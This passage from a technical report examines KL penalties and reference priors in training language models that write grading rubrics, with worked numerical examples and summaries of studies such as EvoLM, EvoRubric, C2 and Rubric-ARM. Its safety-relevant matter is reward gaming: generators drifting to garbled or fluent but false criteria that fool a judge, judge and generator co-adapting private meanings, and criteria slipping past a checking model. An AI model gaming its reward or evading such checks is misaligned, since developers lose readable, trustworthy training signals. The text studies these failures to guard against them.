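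KL(q(c)‖p(c)) = KL(q(z)‖p(z)) + E_q[KL(q(c | z)‖p(c | z))]

The first term penalizes changes to the requirements, the second penalizes changes to their wording, and β multiplies both. Springer and colleagues make the same objection to KL-constrained training in general. They instead have the model write a short annotation of the content before the text, and instruction tuning doesn't change how the model predicts annotations. On the story task, this closed about 85% of the gap in diversity for a 2.5-billion-parameter model. A criterion generator could write a topic such as "refund terms" first and then the criterion, with a different reference or weight for each part.

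### Generic virtues

Instruction-tuned models also tend to write broad criteria. *RubricRAG* (2026) describes rubrics that models write without examples as "typically generic, under-specified", though broadly sensible. This is partly because a criterion such as "Answers the question directly" suits almost any question, so a model can give it a high probability whatever the question is. A specific requirement has to share the remaining probability with hundreds of other details that might have mattered.

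*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared model-written criteria with those of human experts on 1,147 pairs of answers. The experts saw only the instruction, as a question-only generator does. Five model-based methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the experts' criteria, and more than half of the criteria they wrote matched nothing on the experts' lists. In a rated sample, 17.9% of the model-written criteria received the lowest score for necessity, against 10.1% of the human ones. The omissions affected the verdicts. DeepSeek-v3.2's accuracy as a judge was 57.8% with its own rubrics and 84.9% with the experts' rubrics.

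One benchmark instruction is to calculate the savings on 120,000 over 30 years, with no interest rate given. Under the human rubric, the answer must point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic under an assumed rate, so an answer that invents a 3% rate scores higher than one that asks for the rate. A reference model with this tendency would give "asks for the missing interest rate" a low prior probability, and the criterion could appear often only if the preferences outweighed that prior.

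### Fine-tuning the reference on rubrics

A developer can instead fine-tune a model on well-formed rubrics and freeze it as the reference. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) directly compare the three kinds of model as rubric writers in *GenRubric*. They had each model write rubrics for 700 questions and checked whether those rubrics ranked eight answers in the same order as expert rubrics did. The table gives the average rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

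| Size of Qwen3 model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Base, fine-tuned on rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.151 | 0.149 | 0.286 |
| 8 billion | 0.169 | 0.206 | 0.324 |
| 14 billion | 0.160 | 0.178 | 0.383 |

General instruction tuning made little difference, and the base models did slightly better than the instruction-tuned ones on another measure, how often the rubric and the experts chose the same top answer. Fine-tuning on about 207,000 rubrics helped much more. Chen and colleagues tested the models as rubric writers, so the result is only indirect evidence of their value as references, but a model that often writes useful criteria must give them substantial probability.

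The fine-tuned model also picks up the habits of whoever wrote its examples. In *Writer-R1* (2026), a small model learned from 19,000 rubrics produced by a larger one, all with the same layout of dimensions, scope descriptions and scoring descriptions. Used as the reference, such a model would penalise a good criterion written in a different layout. *RubricRAG* found that fine-tuning closely reproduced the wording of human rubrics, but showing the model rubrics from similar questions led to better judgments. Liu and Wang's objection to rubrics written by contrasting two answers also applies here, because a reference model trained on such rubrics would assign low probability to the requirements they omit.

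Fine-tuning also makes a model's output less varied. Springer and colleagues found that output lost variety as a model fitted its fine-tuning data more closely, and that adding examples increased the loss. More varied data may help. In Olmo 3, the instruction-tuned line started from a model that had learned from two teachers, and retraining on data from many sources recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. This suggests drawing the rubrics from several writers, including people.

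Another option is to fit the prior directly to human judgment. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) infers natural-language concepts from a few examples, and adjusts the parameters of its neural prior so that its predictions match people's. For criteria, the equivalent data would be people's ratings of how sensible a criterion sounds for a given question. This is closer to Christiano's original scheme, in which people supplied the prior.

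### The prompt as part of the prior

A language model's probabilities over criteria depend on everything in the prompt, so the prior is p(c | question, instructions), and editing the instructions changes it even with the same model. Suppose the developer in the refund example adds "write checkable criteria" to the reference model's prompt. "Answers the question directly" is hard to check, so it loses probability to the other two readable criteria. The new priors below are invented, and the posteriors use the single recorded choice at β = 1.

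| | Prior, plain prompt | Prior, with the instruction | Posterior, plain prompt | Posterior, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "answers the question directly" | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| B, "states the refund deadline" | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| C, "gives a source for each figure" | 0.099 | 0.299 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| D, the garbled string | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

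Three words have moved B ahead of A by multiplying the odds of B over A by five. One recorded choice multiplies those odds by 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, so the same effect would take between five and six such choices. The odds of B over C fall from 3.0 to 1.7. Further choices like the first could not reverse that change, because B and C predict them equally well.

Normally the generator and the reference should receive the same prompt, so that the penalty measures only what training changed. If the generator's prompt contained the instruction and the reference's did not, the divergence would be 0.37 nats before training began, and the penalty would push the generator to ignore the instruction. Real mismatches can be much larger. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) compared a model with and without a rubric in its prompt as it answered science questions. The two distributions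 differed by an average of 0.376 nats per token, or about 75 nats over a 200-token answer.

A developer can also give the reference and the generator different prompts on purpose. A reference whose prompt includes a style guide and some good examples will pull the generator towards that style, even if the generator is given only the question. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) trains a rubric generator in a related way. The teacher is given the question and a reference answer, the generator gets only the question, and training reduces the KL divergence between them. For a prior over criteria, adding instructions about form is safer than adding information about the answers, because a reference whose prompt contains the preferred answer no longer discourages criteria that merely identify that answer.

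Prompt wording also affects breadth, though not in every model. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on problems with several correct solutions. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training in which a program checks each answer.) When advice about the order of operations was removed from algebra prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol produced about 0.9 more distinct solutions per eight correct answers at both difficulty levels tested. GPT-5.4 produced about 0.8 more at the easier level but only 0.2 more at the harder one. Small models trained on the algebra problems gave a single solution with either wording. On a programming task, the shorter prompt also left out a worked example, and one trained model's chance of solving a problem in eight attempts fell from 81% to zero.

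### Two studies of training with a reference

The same study tested how much diversity a KL penalty preserves. Its models solve problems rather than write criteria, but a checking program can count their solutions exactly. d'Aliberti and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model with a penalty for moving away from its initial version, using six penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.3. They measured diversity as the probability that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions.

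The penalty can preserve only the diversity that the reference model has. On a task that asks for a snack meeting given nutritional limits, the initial model was already diverse, with a score of 0.91. At β = 0.3 the trained model scored 0.93 and solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts. On the algebra task, the same weight gave a diversity of 0.10 and solved only 20.7%. A rival method, which stores one example of each correct solution and keeps training on all of them equally, solved 81.6%. Control runs in a separate part of the study, with neither the penalty nor the stored examples, averaged 46.0% on the algebra task, which suggests that the penalty itself lowered the success rate. Averaged over the three tasks where initial diversity could be measured, keeping diversity with the penalty reduced correctness, although on two of them the reference was diverse enough for the penalty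 to do better than the stored examples.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, reached a similar conclusion by theory. They reduced planning to finding a path through a network of nodes. A small model first learned from random walks and then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise. Without a penalty, the model reached perfect accuracy on its training problems and eventually gave only one path for each. With a penalty of weight λ, they proved that at any stable point each next step k either has probability zero or satisfies

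q(k) ∝ q_base(k) · exp(p(k)/λ)

where p(k) is the probability that the step belongs to a valid path. This is the tilted prior again, one step at a time.

The formula shows why the base model must be capable. Since p(k) lies between 0 and 1, training can raise the probability of a step that always succeeds, relative to a dead end, by at most a factor of exp(1/λ). Suppose the base model gives the right step a probability of 0.01 and a dead end 0.5. At λ = 0.5 the factor is 7.4, and the trained model still takes the dead end nearly seven times as often as the right step. At λ = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and the model takes the right step about 440 times as often as the dead end. Wang and colleagues found that a larger λ gave more varied paths and lower training accuracy. It reduced overfitting but also limited how far accuracy on new problems could rise.

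Like the right step, a sound criterion can be penalized for being unfamiliar. For example, "Tells the customer to photograph the damage before posting the coat" might explain many choices, but the penalty will discourage it if the reference model gives it a very low probability. The developer can lower the penalty weight, which also weakens the protection against garbled text, or find a reference model that gives the criterion a higher probability.

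### Fixed and refreshed references

A reference that suits the start of training may hinder it later. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that, for a model that writes research plans, runs without the KL penalty eventually did better than runs with it. On some guidelines, such as giving a detailed and specific solution, the penalised model got worse as training continued. Instead of dropping the penalty, a developer can replace the reference with a recent copy of the generator.

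Refreshing removes the penalty on everything the generator has changed so far. If each round of training reaches its optimum, the first round produces p(c) · exp(R(c)/β), up to a constant. The second round starts from that distribution and multiplies it by exp(R(c)/β) again. After k rounds the generator's distribution is

q_k(c) ∝ p(c) · exp(k · R(c)/β)

which is what a fixed reference would give with a penalty weight of β/k. In the refund example with β = 1, the rounds proceed as follows.

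| Rounds | A | B | C | D (garbled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.004 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 0.0001 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The first ten rounds help by moving the generator from a vague criterion to two specific ones. By round 30 it mostly writes the garbled string. Someone watching the reported divergence would see nothing wrong, because no round moves the generator more than about 0.01 nats from its current reference. The thirty divergences add up to less than a third of a nat, but the final generator is 3.8 nats from the original prior. The KL divergence from the original model can be much larger than the sum of the divergences between successive models, so a developer who refreshes the reference should also keep measuring against the original.

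GRPO's limit on step size has the same weakness. It compares each update with a recent version of the generator, so it acts like a constantly refreshed reference and prevents sudden jumps but not slow drift.

Real training also loses criteria by accident. The formula keeps B three times as probable as C through every round, but a generator that learns from small samples might stop writing C because C did not come up for a while. A fixed reference still gives C a probability of 0.099, so the penalty pushes C's probability back up. If the reference is refreshed after C has disappeared, it gives C almost no probability, and the penalty then keeps C rare.

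Two penalties at once can limit the drift and still allow updates. Give the original prior p a weight of β₁ and the most recent copy of the generator a weight of β₂. The optimum of each round is then

q_{k+1}(c) ∝ p(c)^a · q_k(c)^(1−a) · exp(R(c)/(β₁ + β₂)), with a = β₁/(β₁ + β₂)

If this is repeated, the generator converges to p(c) · exp(R(c)/β₁), the optimum for the original prior alone, rather than drifting indefinitely. The second penalty makes the steps smaller without changing this endpoint, which the first penalty determines. With β₁ = 0.1, the refund generator would settle at the ten-round distribution in the table, with D at 0.02, however many refreshes followed.

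A fixed reference is the better default when the judge has flaws that a generator could exploit and people must be able to read the criteria throughout a long run. Refreshing the reference makes more sense when the original no longer describes good criteria well. In EvoLM, for instance, the chatbot improves as the rubrics do, so every answer may eventually meet a requirement that separated good answers from bad ones early on. It is safest to refresh after people have read a sample of the generator's current criteria, because the new reference is a copy of the generator, and the penalty will no longer discourage any odd phrasing it has picked up.

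## What the penalty protects and what it misses

A KL penalty adds up the differences between the generator and the prior at each token. A strange word therefore raises the penalty sharply, while a false statement in ordinary words may hardly change it.

### The penalty token by token

The probability of a text is a product over its tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio between two such probabilities is a sum:

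log q(c) − log p(c) = Σ_t [log q(c_t | c_<t) − log p(c_t | c_<t)]

Here c_t is the token at position t and c_<t is everything before it. Averaging this sum over the generator's outputs gives the reverse KL.

Suppose the generator writes "states the refund" with the same probabilities as the prior, so these tokens add nothing to the penalty. It then writes one particular final word 90% of the time. The table shows how much that word adds each time the generator writes it, for four possible words with invented prior probabilities.

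| Final word | Prior probability p | ln(0.9/p), in nats |
|---|---|---|
| deadline | 0.10 | 2.2 |
| amount | 0.08 | 2.4 |
| proviso | 0.0002 | 8.4 |
| a garbled token | 0.000001 | 13.7 |

If annotators chose answers that gave the deadline, "states the refund amount" misdescribes their preference, yet the wrong word adds only 0.2 nats more to the penalty than the right one. The garbled token adds 11.5 nats more. "Proviso" is a good word but adds 6.2 nats more, so the penalty also discourages rare but precise terms.

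The divergence weights each of these terms by how often the generator writes the word. A generator that ended the criterion with the garbled token only once in a hundred times would add 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.000001), or 0.09 nats. The penalty can therefore prevent constant gibberish and still allow an occasional garbled criterion. Repetition weakens the penalty further, because the prior computes each probability from the preceding text and language models assign higher probability to tokens that have already appeared. Later copies of a strange token therefore usually add much less than the first.

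Whether 11.5 nats is enough to keep the generator from producing the garbled token depends on the penalty weight. EvoLM (Li et al.) uses a weight of 0.001, so the token lowers the objective by 0.0115. The reward multiplies the judge's score margin by 0.7, so a 0.017 increase in the margin would offset the penalty.

### The pressure on length

At each position, the average term is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. It cannot be negative, so the penalty can accumulate as the text gets longer. A generator that differs from the prior by 0.1 nats per token adds 1 nat over ten tokens and 5 nats over fifty.

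Extra length adds nothing to the penalty if the generator continues just as the prior would. The penalty also applies to the choice to stop, because a language model ends a text by writing a special end token. If the prior stops after "deadline" 30% of the time, a generator that always stops there adds ln(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats, and one that never stops there adds ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats. The penalty thus pulls the generator towards the prior's usual length, which may be longer than the developer wants. Rewarding a high log p(c) alone would instead favour the shortest possible text, because every added token lowers log p(c).

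This pressure can depend on whether the training program averages the penalty over a text's length. The GRPO formula in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* divides each text's token-level reward terms by the text's length. If a program averages the penalty in the same way, the garbled token's extra 11.5 nats become 1.15 in a ten-token criterion and 0.23 in a fifty-token rubric, so the penalty discourages odd words less in long rubrics.

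### Fluent, parseable, meaningful and true

People who call a criterion readable may mean several things. It is fluent if it looks like ordinary language, parseable if a program can extract it and its weight, and meaningful if a person can apply it to an answer. It is true of the preferences if a person who applied it would mostly make the recorded choices. A criterion can have some of these properties without the others, as some possible outputs for the refund question show.

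| Output | Fluent | Parseable | Meaningful | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "states the refund deadline", in a list with weights | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| the same advice in a paragraph without weights | yes | no | yes | yes |
| "shows appropriate refund alignment", in a list with weights | yes | yes | no | no |
| "apologises to the customer twice", in a list with weights | yes | yes | yes | no |
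| a garbled string in a list with weights | no | yes | no | no |

The KL penalty directly protects only fluency. It can indirectly support the other properties, since an instruction-tuned prior usually writes a weighted list when asked for one. A format reward encourages parseability, and predictive fit rewards truth if the judge understands the criterion as a person would. No term in the objective measures whether a person could apply the criterion.

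Earlier research on sentence compression dealt with a similar problem. In 2016, Yishu Miao and Phil Blunsom built a model whose latent variable was a sentence. One network shortened a sentence, another reconstructed the original from the short version, and a pretrained language model served as the prior over short versions. SEQ3, which Christos Baziotis and colleagues introduced in 2019, also compressed and rebuilt sentences under a language-model prior. Its objective added terms for length and for staying on the original's topic, because fluent text can be about the wrong thing. An inferred criterion is the same kind of hidden text, but it is used to reconstruct a recorded choice instead of a sentence.

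### EvoLM's rubrics during training

Li and colleagues measured parseability by counting valid rubrics after 1,000 training steps for four combinations of prompt and reward. At the start of each run, more than 85% of the rubrics were valid.

| Prompt and reward | Valid rubrics | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Trained chatbot's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for 5 to 10 criteria, 0-or-1 reward | 33% | 38.9% | 67.6% |
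| Main prompt, 0-or-1 reward | 23% | 37.9% | 69.5% |
| Main prompt, score margin | 67% | 37.2% | 66.9% |
| Main prompt, score margin and format reward | 99% | 46.0% | 69.3% |

The KL weight of 0.001 was too small to preserve the format. Some format errors would be hard for any KL penalty to prevent. For example, a rubric is valid only if its weights sum to between 0.85 and 1.15, so changing one weight from 0.4 to 0.7 can make it invalid, but the prior may assign the two digits similar probabilities. The margin reward slowed the decline because, according to the paper, well-formed rubrics produced more informative score gaps. Another option is a heavier KL penalty, and DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model from 2025, was trained with one in place of a format reward.

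The run in which only 23% of rubrics were valid produced the highest-scoring chatbot, though by just 0.2 points. The judge is a language model, so it may be able to use a rubric that a parser rejects. A high chatbot score is therefore weak evidence that developers could read or edit the rubrics used to train it.

In the main run, the average criterion grew from 59 to 112 characters, while the number of criteria per rubric fell from 3.7 to 3.0. The extra 53 characters are roughly a dozen tokens. If each token added 0.1 nats, the penalty would lower the objective by about 0.001 per criterion, so it could have done little to limit the growth.

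The longer criteria were often clearer. One test prompt asked for a three-paragraph summary that used the word "innovation" at least twice in each paragraph and avoided two other words. The untrained model wrote labels such as "Keyword Frequency", without specifying the keyword or how often it should appear. The trained generator named the keyword, the minimum count and the forbidden words. Its criteria are less likely under the prior and more useful to a person.

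The same criterion broke the rule in the generator's prompt that each criterion should target exactly one aspect. It combined the checks for the required keyword and the forbidden words, so a person who objected to one check could not delete it without losing the other. The parser accepts such a criterion, and the penalty does little to discourage it because its wording is ordinary.

Li and colleagues identified the 19.3% of trained criteria that contained an expected value by searching for numbers, formulas and exact strings across 100 test prompts. The figure therefore includes values specified in the question and does not measure whether the values are correct. The prompt also encouraged such criteria, with an instruction that, for a question with a short checkable answer, the most important criterion should state that answer and carry a weight such as 0.8. With the alternative prompt,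 which lacks this instruction, only 7.3% of criteria contained a specific value at the end of training, and the generator instead lengthened its lists from 4.9 to 11.4 criteria.

The penalty can be as low for a criterion with a wrong value as for one with the right value. In the paper's geometry problem, a criterion that requires a maximum area of 124 instead of 144 would differ by only one digit. EvoLM often treats a chatbot's later answer as better than its earlier one, so if the later answer gave 124, the wrong criterion would also score well on predictive fit.

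Comparison with expert rubrics gives some evidence that the criteria were sound. Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to rank pairs of answers by rubrics that experts had written for health and research questions. They checked how often EvoLM's small judge, using generated rubrics, ranked the pairs in the same order. Trained rubrics gave 58.4% agreement on the health questions and 59.3% on the research questions, against 53.0% and 57.2% for rubrics from the untrained model. Guessing would give about 50%. Training therefore improved agreement, but the judge still disagreed with GPT-4.1 on about four in ten pairs.

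### A frozen model that checks each criterion

In *EvoRubric*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model without a KL penalty to write both answers and criteria. Their printed objective has no KL term, and their table of settings lists the KL weight as 0.0. They did keep a frozen copy of the initial model, but used it to accept or reject each new criterion.

For each question, the model writes eight answers. It then receives those answers, a fixed set of basic criteria and up to ten criteria stored from earlier visits to the question. It writes four new rubrics meant to capture differences the existing criteria miss. The frozen copy rejects faulty criteria, and another frozen model, GPT-OSS-120B, scores the answers using the remaining criteria.

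EvoRubric uses no recorded preferences. A rubric's reward is higher if more of its criteria pass the check, if more of them separate the eight answers, and if its scores correlate with those from the other rubrics. Malformed output receives a reward of −2, and further penalties limit the number of criteria and the length of the text. After a check for exact duplicates, EvoRubric adds to the store the criteria from the rubric that agrees best with the others.

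Three annotators experienced with medical rubrics audited the stored criteria for 20 medical questions and decided by majority vote which were valid. The table shows their counts at the end of training for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Fault | Without the checking model (192 criteria) | With it (157 criteria) |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with medical facts | 30 | 4 |
| Repeats another criterion | 15 | 2 |
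| Requires an irrelevant style | 10 | 2 |
| Rewards length for its own sake | 10 | 0 |
| Cannot be measured | 5 | 0 |
| Is trivial | 5 | 0 |
| All invalid criteria | 75 (39.06%) | 8 (5.10%) |

The audit had no category for gibberish. The closest was "cannot be measured", which covered only five criteria, so most of the faults were probably in readable text. For example, according to a valid criterion in the paper about storing insulin, rapid-acting insulin often keeps for around 28 days at room temperature and insulin degludec may keep for up to 56. A criterion that gave 56 days for rapid-acting insulin could be dangerous, but it would read just as well, so a KL penalty would do little to stop it.

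These results do not show that a generator can safely do without the penalty. The runs lasted only about 190 updates (four passes through 3,000 questions in batches of 64), compared with 1,000 steps in EvoLM, and the generator's wording may still drift with longer training.

The checking model also has limits. Its instructions list the same six faults as the audit, so the audit measures how well the model caught those six and could have missed others. Its verdicts matched the annotators' 78.5% of the time. Even with checking, the share of invalid criteria rose from 1.08% after the first pass through the data to 5.10% after the fourth, compared with a rise from 12.08% to 39.06% without checking. The generator earns reward for passing the check, so it may learn to write criteria whose faults the checking model misses.

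Invalid criteria also affected the answers. On LLMEval-Med, a medical benchmark, the full system scored 53.75. The version without the checking model scored 47.81, below the model's score of 49.25 before training. On HealthBench, removing the checking model lowered the score less, from 45.13 to 43.13.

### Whether people and judges understand a criterion alike

Predictive fit measures how a criterion affects one judge, and another reader may understand the same words differently. On RewardBench 2, EvoLM's trained rubrics helped a larger judge from the training judge's model family far more than they helped judges from other families. OLMo-3-7B improved from 40.5% to 43.9%, but the entire gain came from questions with several equally good answers. Its average over the other five categories fell from 42.1% to 41.2%, with the largest losses in mathematics and in staying on topic. Mistral-7B's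 score fell slightly on RewardBench 2, but on JudgeBench, another test of evaluators, its overall accuracy rose from 24.6% to 35.7% with the trained rubrics.

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) studied disagreements of this kind for lists of principles that language models had inferred from preferences. They divided the procedure into proposing principles, applying each principle to a pair of answers, and combining the results into a choice. They ran it on all 18 combinations of three preference datasets and six models.

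The first comparison kept the principles fixed and changed how the results were combined. In one version, a language model read the whole list and picked an answer. In the other, a model voted using each principle separately, and a program counted the votes. The two versions picked the same answer 73.4% of the time. A plain list has no rule for cases where "is concise" favours one answer and "gives full details" favours the other, so each method settles such conflicts in its own way.

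A second test checked whether models interpreted individual principles the same way. When two models both judged a principle relevant to a pair, they agreed about 73% of the time on which answer it favoured. Some of the disagreement was noise, since a model that applied the same principle twice reached the same verdict only 80.5% of the time. The rest suggests that the models interpreted some principles differently.

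No people applied the principles in these tests, but the figures still imply a minimum gap between models and people. When two models favour different answers, at most one of them can agree with a given person. If the models disagree on 27% of pairs, they must differ from that person on an average of at least 13.5% of pairs. The true gap could be much larger, because two models can share a misunderstanding.

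A judge can also fill gaps in a vague criterion with its own preferences. For example, "is a good answer" is fluent and parseable, and a capable judge would predict many choices with it, but a person would learn almost nothing from it about why annotators chose as they did. On unseen pairs, the language model that read the full list matched 64.5% of the recorded choices, while the vote count matched 60.7%. Clifford and colleagues attribute part of the model's accuracy to its own unstated way of deciding.

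One way to measure how much a criterion's words contribute is to run the judge with and without them. *C2* computes how much a rubric changes the probability that the judge assigns to the recorded choice. Subtracting the no-rubric result would not change the training objective's optimum, because for a given pair it shifts every criterion's fit by the same amount. But the difference lets a reader see whether the judge's success depended on the criterion.

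For most rubrics from an untrained model, the change was close to zero. To test whether rubric quality mattered, the study had GPT-5 grade several rubrics for each of 300 difficult pairs. The table shows the accuracy of two judges the study had already trained on preferences.

| Judge's base model | No rubric | Random rubric | High-graded rubric | Low-graded rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B-SFT | 50.3% | 48.3% | 58.5% | 39.6% |
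| Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 62.4% | 74.7% | 49.3% |

GPT-5 graded rubrics partly on how well they distinguished the preferred answer from the rejected one, so the sorting itself explains some of the gap. The low-graded rubrics still lowered accuracy by more than ten points, and they were ordinary samples from an untrained model. If that model were the prior, a generator that copied it exactly would have zero divergence and still write misleading rubrics like these.

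Training the judge along with the generator makes shared misunderstandings more likely. Rubric-ARM, the method in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trains both, using two copies of Qwen3-8B. Both first learn from example rubrics and judgments. The judge then trains on fixed rubrics and is rewarded for picking the answer recorded as preferred. Next, the generator trains with the judge fixed, receiving a reward of 1 if its rubric leads the judge to pick the preferred answer and 0 otherwise. The two stages alternate for three rounds.

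The judge trains first because a poor judge gives the generator a noisy signal. In the paper's analysis, the generator's updates vary because of the judge's uncertainty about each rubric and because different rubrics lead to different success rates. Keeping the rubrics fixed removes the second source of variation from the judge's updates. When the generator trained first, average benchmark accuracy fell from 74.8% to 72.4%.

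Both models have a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, but this does little to keep how the judge applies a criterion fixed. Suppose the original judge would choose answer 2 on some criterion with probability 0.2, and the trained judge chooses it with probability 0.99. The verdict token then adds about 1.5 nats to the KL divergence, or 0.0015 to the weighted penalty, while a correct verdict receives a reward of 1. The generator and judge could therefore come to use an ordinary phrase in an unusual sense without much increase in either model's penalty. Rubric-ARM's format reward does not address this, because it applies to the judge's output and only requires the judge to discuss each criterion before giving a verdict.

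The rubrics shown in the paper are easy to read. For a question about whether a thumb war is violent, the rubric requires the answer to address thumb wars directly, and the judge rejects an answer about armed conflict. Rubric-ARM also beat an earlier system that trained its generator and judge separately, by 74.8% to 70.1%. But the paper tests the rubrics with the judge that trained alongside them, so the gain could come from better criteria, a judge that has become better at using them, or both.

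### Frozen judges, several judges and human readers

Freezing the judge prevents it from being trained alongside the generator to give words private meanings, but the generator can still learn to use phrases that the judge already scores incorrectly. Developers should use a different judge for the final evaluation, because otherwise both evaluations may contain the same mistakes. Guan and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as the judge during training and a Claude model for the final scores.

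A judge can also learn to reject bad rubrics. For each preference pair, *C2* samples 16 rubrics and keeps the one that moves the judge most towards the right answer and the one that moves it most towards the wrong answer. The generator learns to favour the helpful rubric, and the judge learns to ignore the misleading one. With Qwen3-8B, *C2* averaged 78.5% accuracy over four benchmarks, against 75.6% for a judge that used rubrics from an untrained generator and 74.7% for one that used none. With Tulu3-8B, rubrics from an untrained generator reduced accuracy from 55.0% to 52.8%, while *C2* raised it to 58.3%. *C2* helps with rubrics that mislead the judge, but it still counts a rubric as helpful if it leads the judge to the right answer for reasons no person would recognise.

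Using several judges makes it harder for the generator to rely on the quirks of one. Li and colleagues trained generators with five small models from four families and tried three ways of combining their scores. With OLMo-3-7B as the new judge, the best combination gave the generator a higher reward when more judges preferred the right answer and when the judges agreed across pairs. It raised OLMo's average on JudgeBench from 40.2% to 46.2%. The other two combinations, which relied mainly on the average score margin, lowered it to 38.0% and 31.1%. Every combination also produced a weaker chatbot than the single judge did, with averages between 66.2% and 67.7% against 69.3%. Li and colleagues suggest that the judges used the scoring scale differently, which made the training signal less clear.

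Clearer criteria can also reduce the judge's freedom to interpret them. Clifford and colleagues discarded weak principles early and had a model rewrite borderline ones using examples of where they succeeded and failed. Agreement between the language-model judge and the vote count rose from 73.4% to 78.4%, and the vote count became nearly as accurate as the judge (64.6% against 65.5%). A developer could then use the vote count, which people can check line by line, with little loss of accuracy. The rewriting did not significantly improve agreement between different models on what a single principle meant.

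Only human readers can test directly whether a criterion is meaningful to people. A developer can show a reader the question, the criterion and both answers, without the recorded choice, and ask which answer the criterion favours. The developer can then compare the reader's verdict with the judge's, to test whether they understand the criterion the same way, and with the recorded choice, to test whether the criterion fits the preferences. The reader must also be able to say that the criterion doesn't apply or makes no sense.

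The sample does not need to be large to reveal a common fault. If 5% of criteria are invalid, as in the EvoRubric run with the checking model, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If 1% are invalid, the same chance requires a sample of about 300. Sorting criteria by their largest single-token penalty will help the reader find garbled wording sooner. Fluent but false criteria will not stand out in that list, so it is better to look for them among the pairs where two judges disagree about what the criterion favours.

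## Setting the penalty weight

The penalty weight β sets how much predictive fit the generator must gain to justify each nat of divergence from the prior. If β is too low, a garbled criterion beats a readable one by fitting the preferences slightly better. If β is too high, the generator copies the prior and learns little from the preferences. A suitable value depends on the scale of the reward, the number of preference pairs behind each criterion and the details of the training program, so a weight that works in one system may have almost no effect in another.

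### The trade-off in the refund example

Under a reverse KL penalty, the best generator writes each criterion c with probability proportional to p(c) · exp(R(c)/β). Because R(c) is the log of the judge's probability, this expression equals the prior times the judge's probability raised to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1, the judge's probability of 0.80 for B becomes 0.80¹⁰ = 0.107 and its 0.60 for A becomes 0.006, so the generator writes B more often than A despite A's higher prior.

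| β | A | B | C | D (garbled) | Judge's mean probability of the recorded choice | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 35% | 12% | 0.1% | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 8% | 68% | 22% | 1.9% | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 0.4% | 64% | 21% | 15% | 0.83 | 1.4 |
| 0.03 | under 0.01% | 19% | 6% | 75% | 0.94 | 4.9 |
| 0.02 | under 0.01% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 99% | 0.99 | 6.8 |

Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 helps a human reader, because two specific criteria replace a vague one. Lowering it further mostly helps D. The judge's mean probability rises with each row down the table, so choosing a generator by that number alone would select the worst one.

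B and D are equally probable when D's advantage in fit exactly offsets B's advantage in prior probability:

(0.99/0.80)^(1/β) = 0.300/0.001 = 300

Taking logarithms gives β = ln(0.99/0.80)/ln(300) = 0.213/5.70, or about 0.037. In general, the crossover between two criteria is the difference in their fit divided by the difference in their log prior probabilities. A real garbled string would be much less probable than D. If its log prior probability were 80 nats below B's, the crossover would fall to about 0.0027, still above the 0.001 that Li and colleagues used in EvoLM, although their reward is a score margin and not a log-probability.

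β is also the slope of a curve. Plot the best generator's average fit against its divergence for every value of β, and the slope at each point equals the β that produced it. Between the prior and the generator at β = 0.1, average fit rises by 0.155 nats for 0.64 nats of divergence, or 0.24 per nat. Between β = 0.1 and β = 0.02 it rises by another 0.23 nats, but the divergence grows by 6.2 nats, so the gain is only 0.04 per nat. The generator spends nearly all of that extra divergence on writing D.

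### Many pairs behind one criterion

The table assumes a single recorded choice. Summing the log-likelihoods of N similar pairs acts like using one pair with a penalty weight of β/N. D overtakes B once β/N falls below 0.037, which takes 27 pairs at β = 1.

Many training programs average the reward over pairs instead of adding it up. This divides the reward by the number of pairs, N, so a developer who wants the true posterior should set β to 1/N. A weight of 0.001 would suit a criterion fitted to a thousand pairs. EvoLM, however, scores each rubric on one pair at a time, so the same weight has roughly the effect of counting each choice a thousand times.

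Extra pairs strengthen the case for D only if the string also predicts the recorded choices on them. Suppose D gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.99 on some pairs and 0.5 on the rest, while B gives 0.80 on all of them. D then has the better average fit only if it gives 0.99 on more than 69% of the pairs. Below that share, each further pair favors B on average. A developer who adds pairs should therefore look for different kinds of question and answer, because near-copies of existing pairs mainly amplify whatever flaw the judge already has.

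### A ceiling on divergence

A simple argument limits how far the penalty lets the generator move. The generator could always copy the prior, which has zero divergence, so the best generator q\* must do at least as well as that:

E_q\*[R] − β · KL(q\*‖p) ≥ E_p[R]

Rearranging this, and noting that two average rewards cannot differ by more than the whole range of the reward, gives

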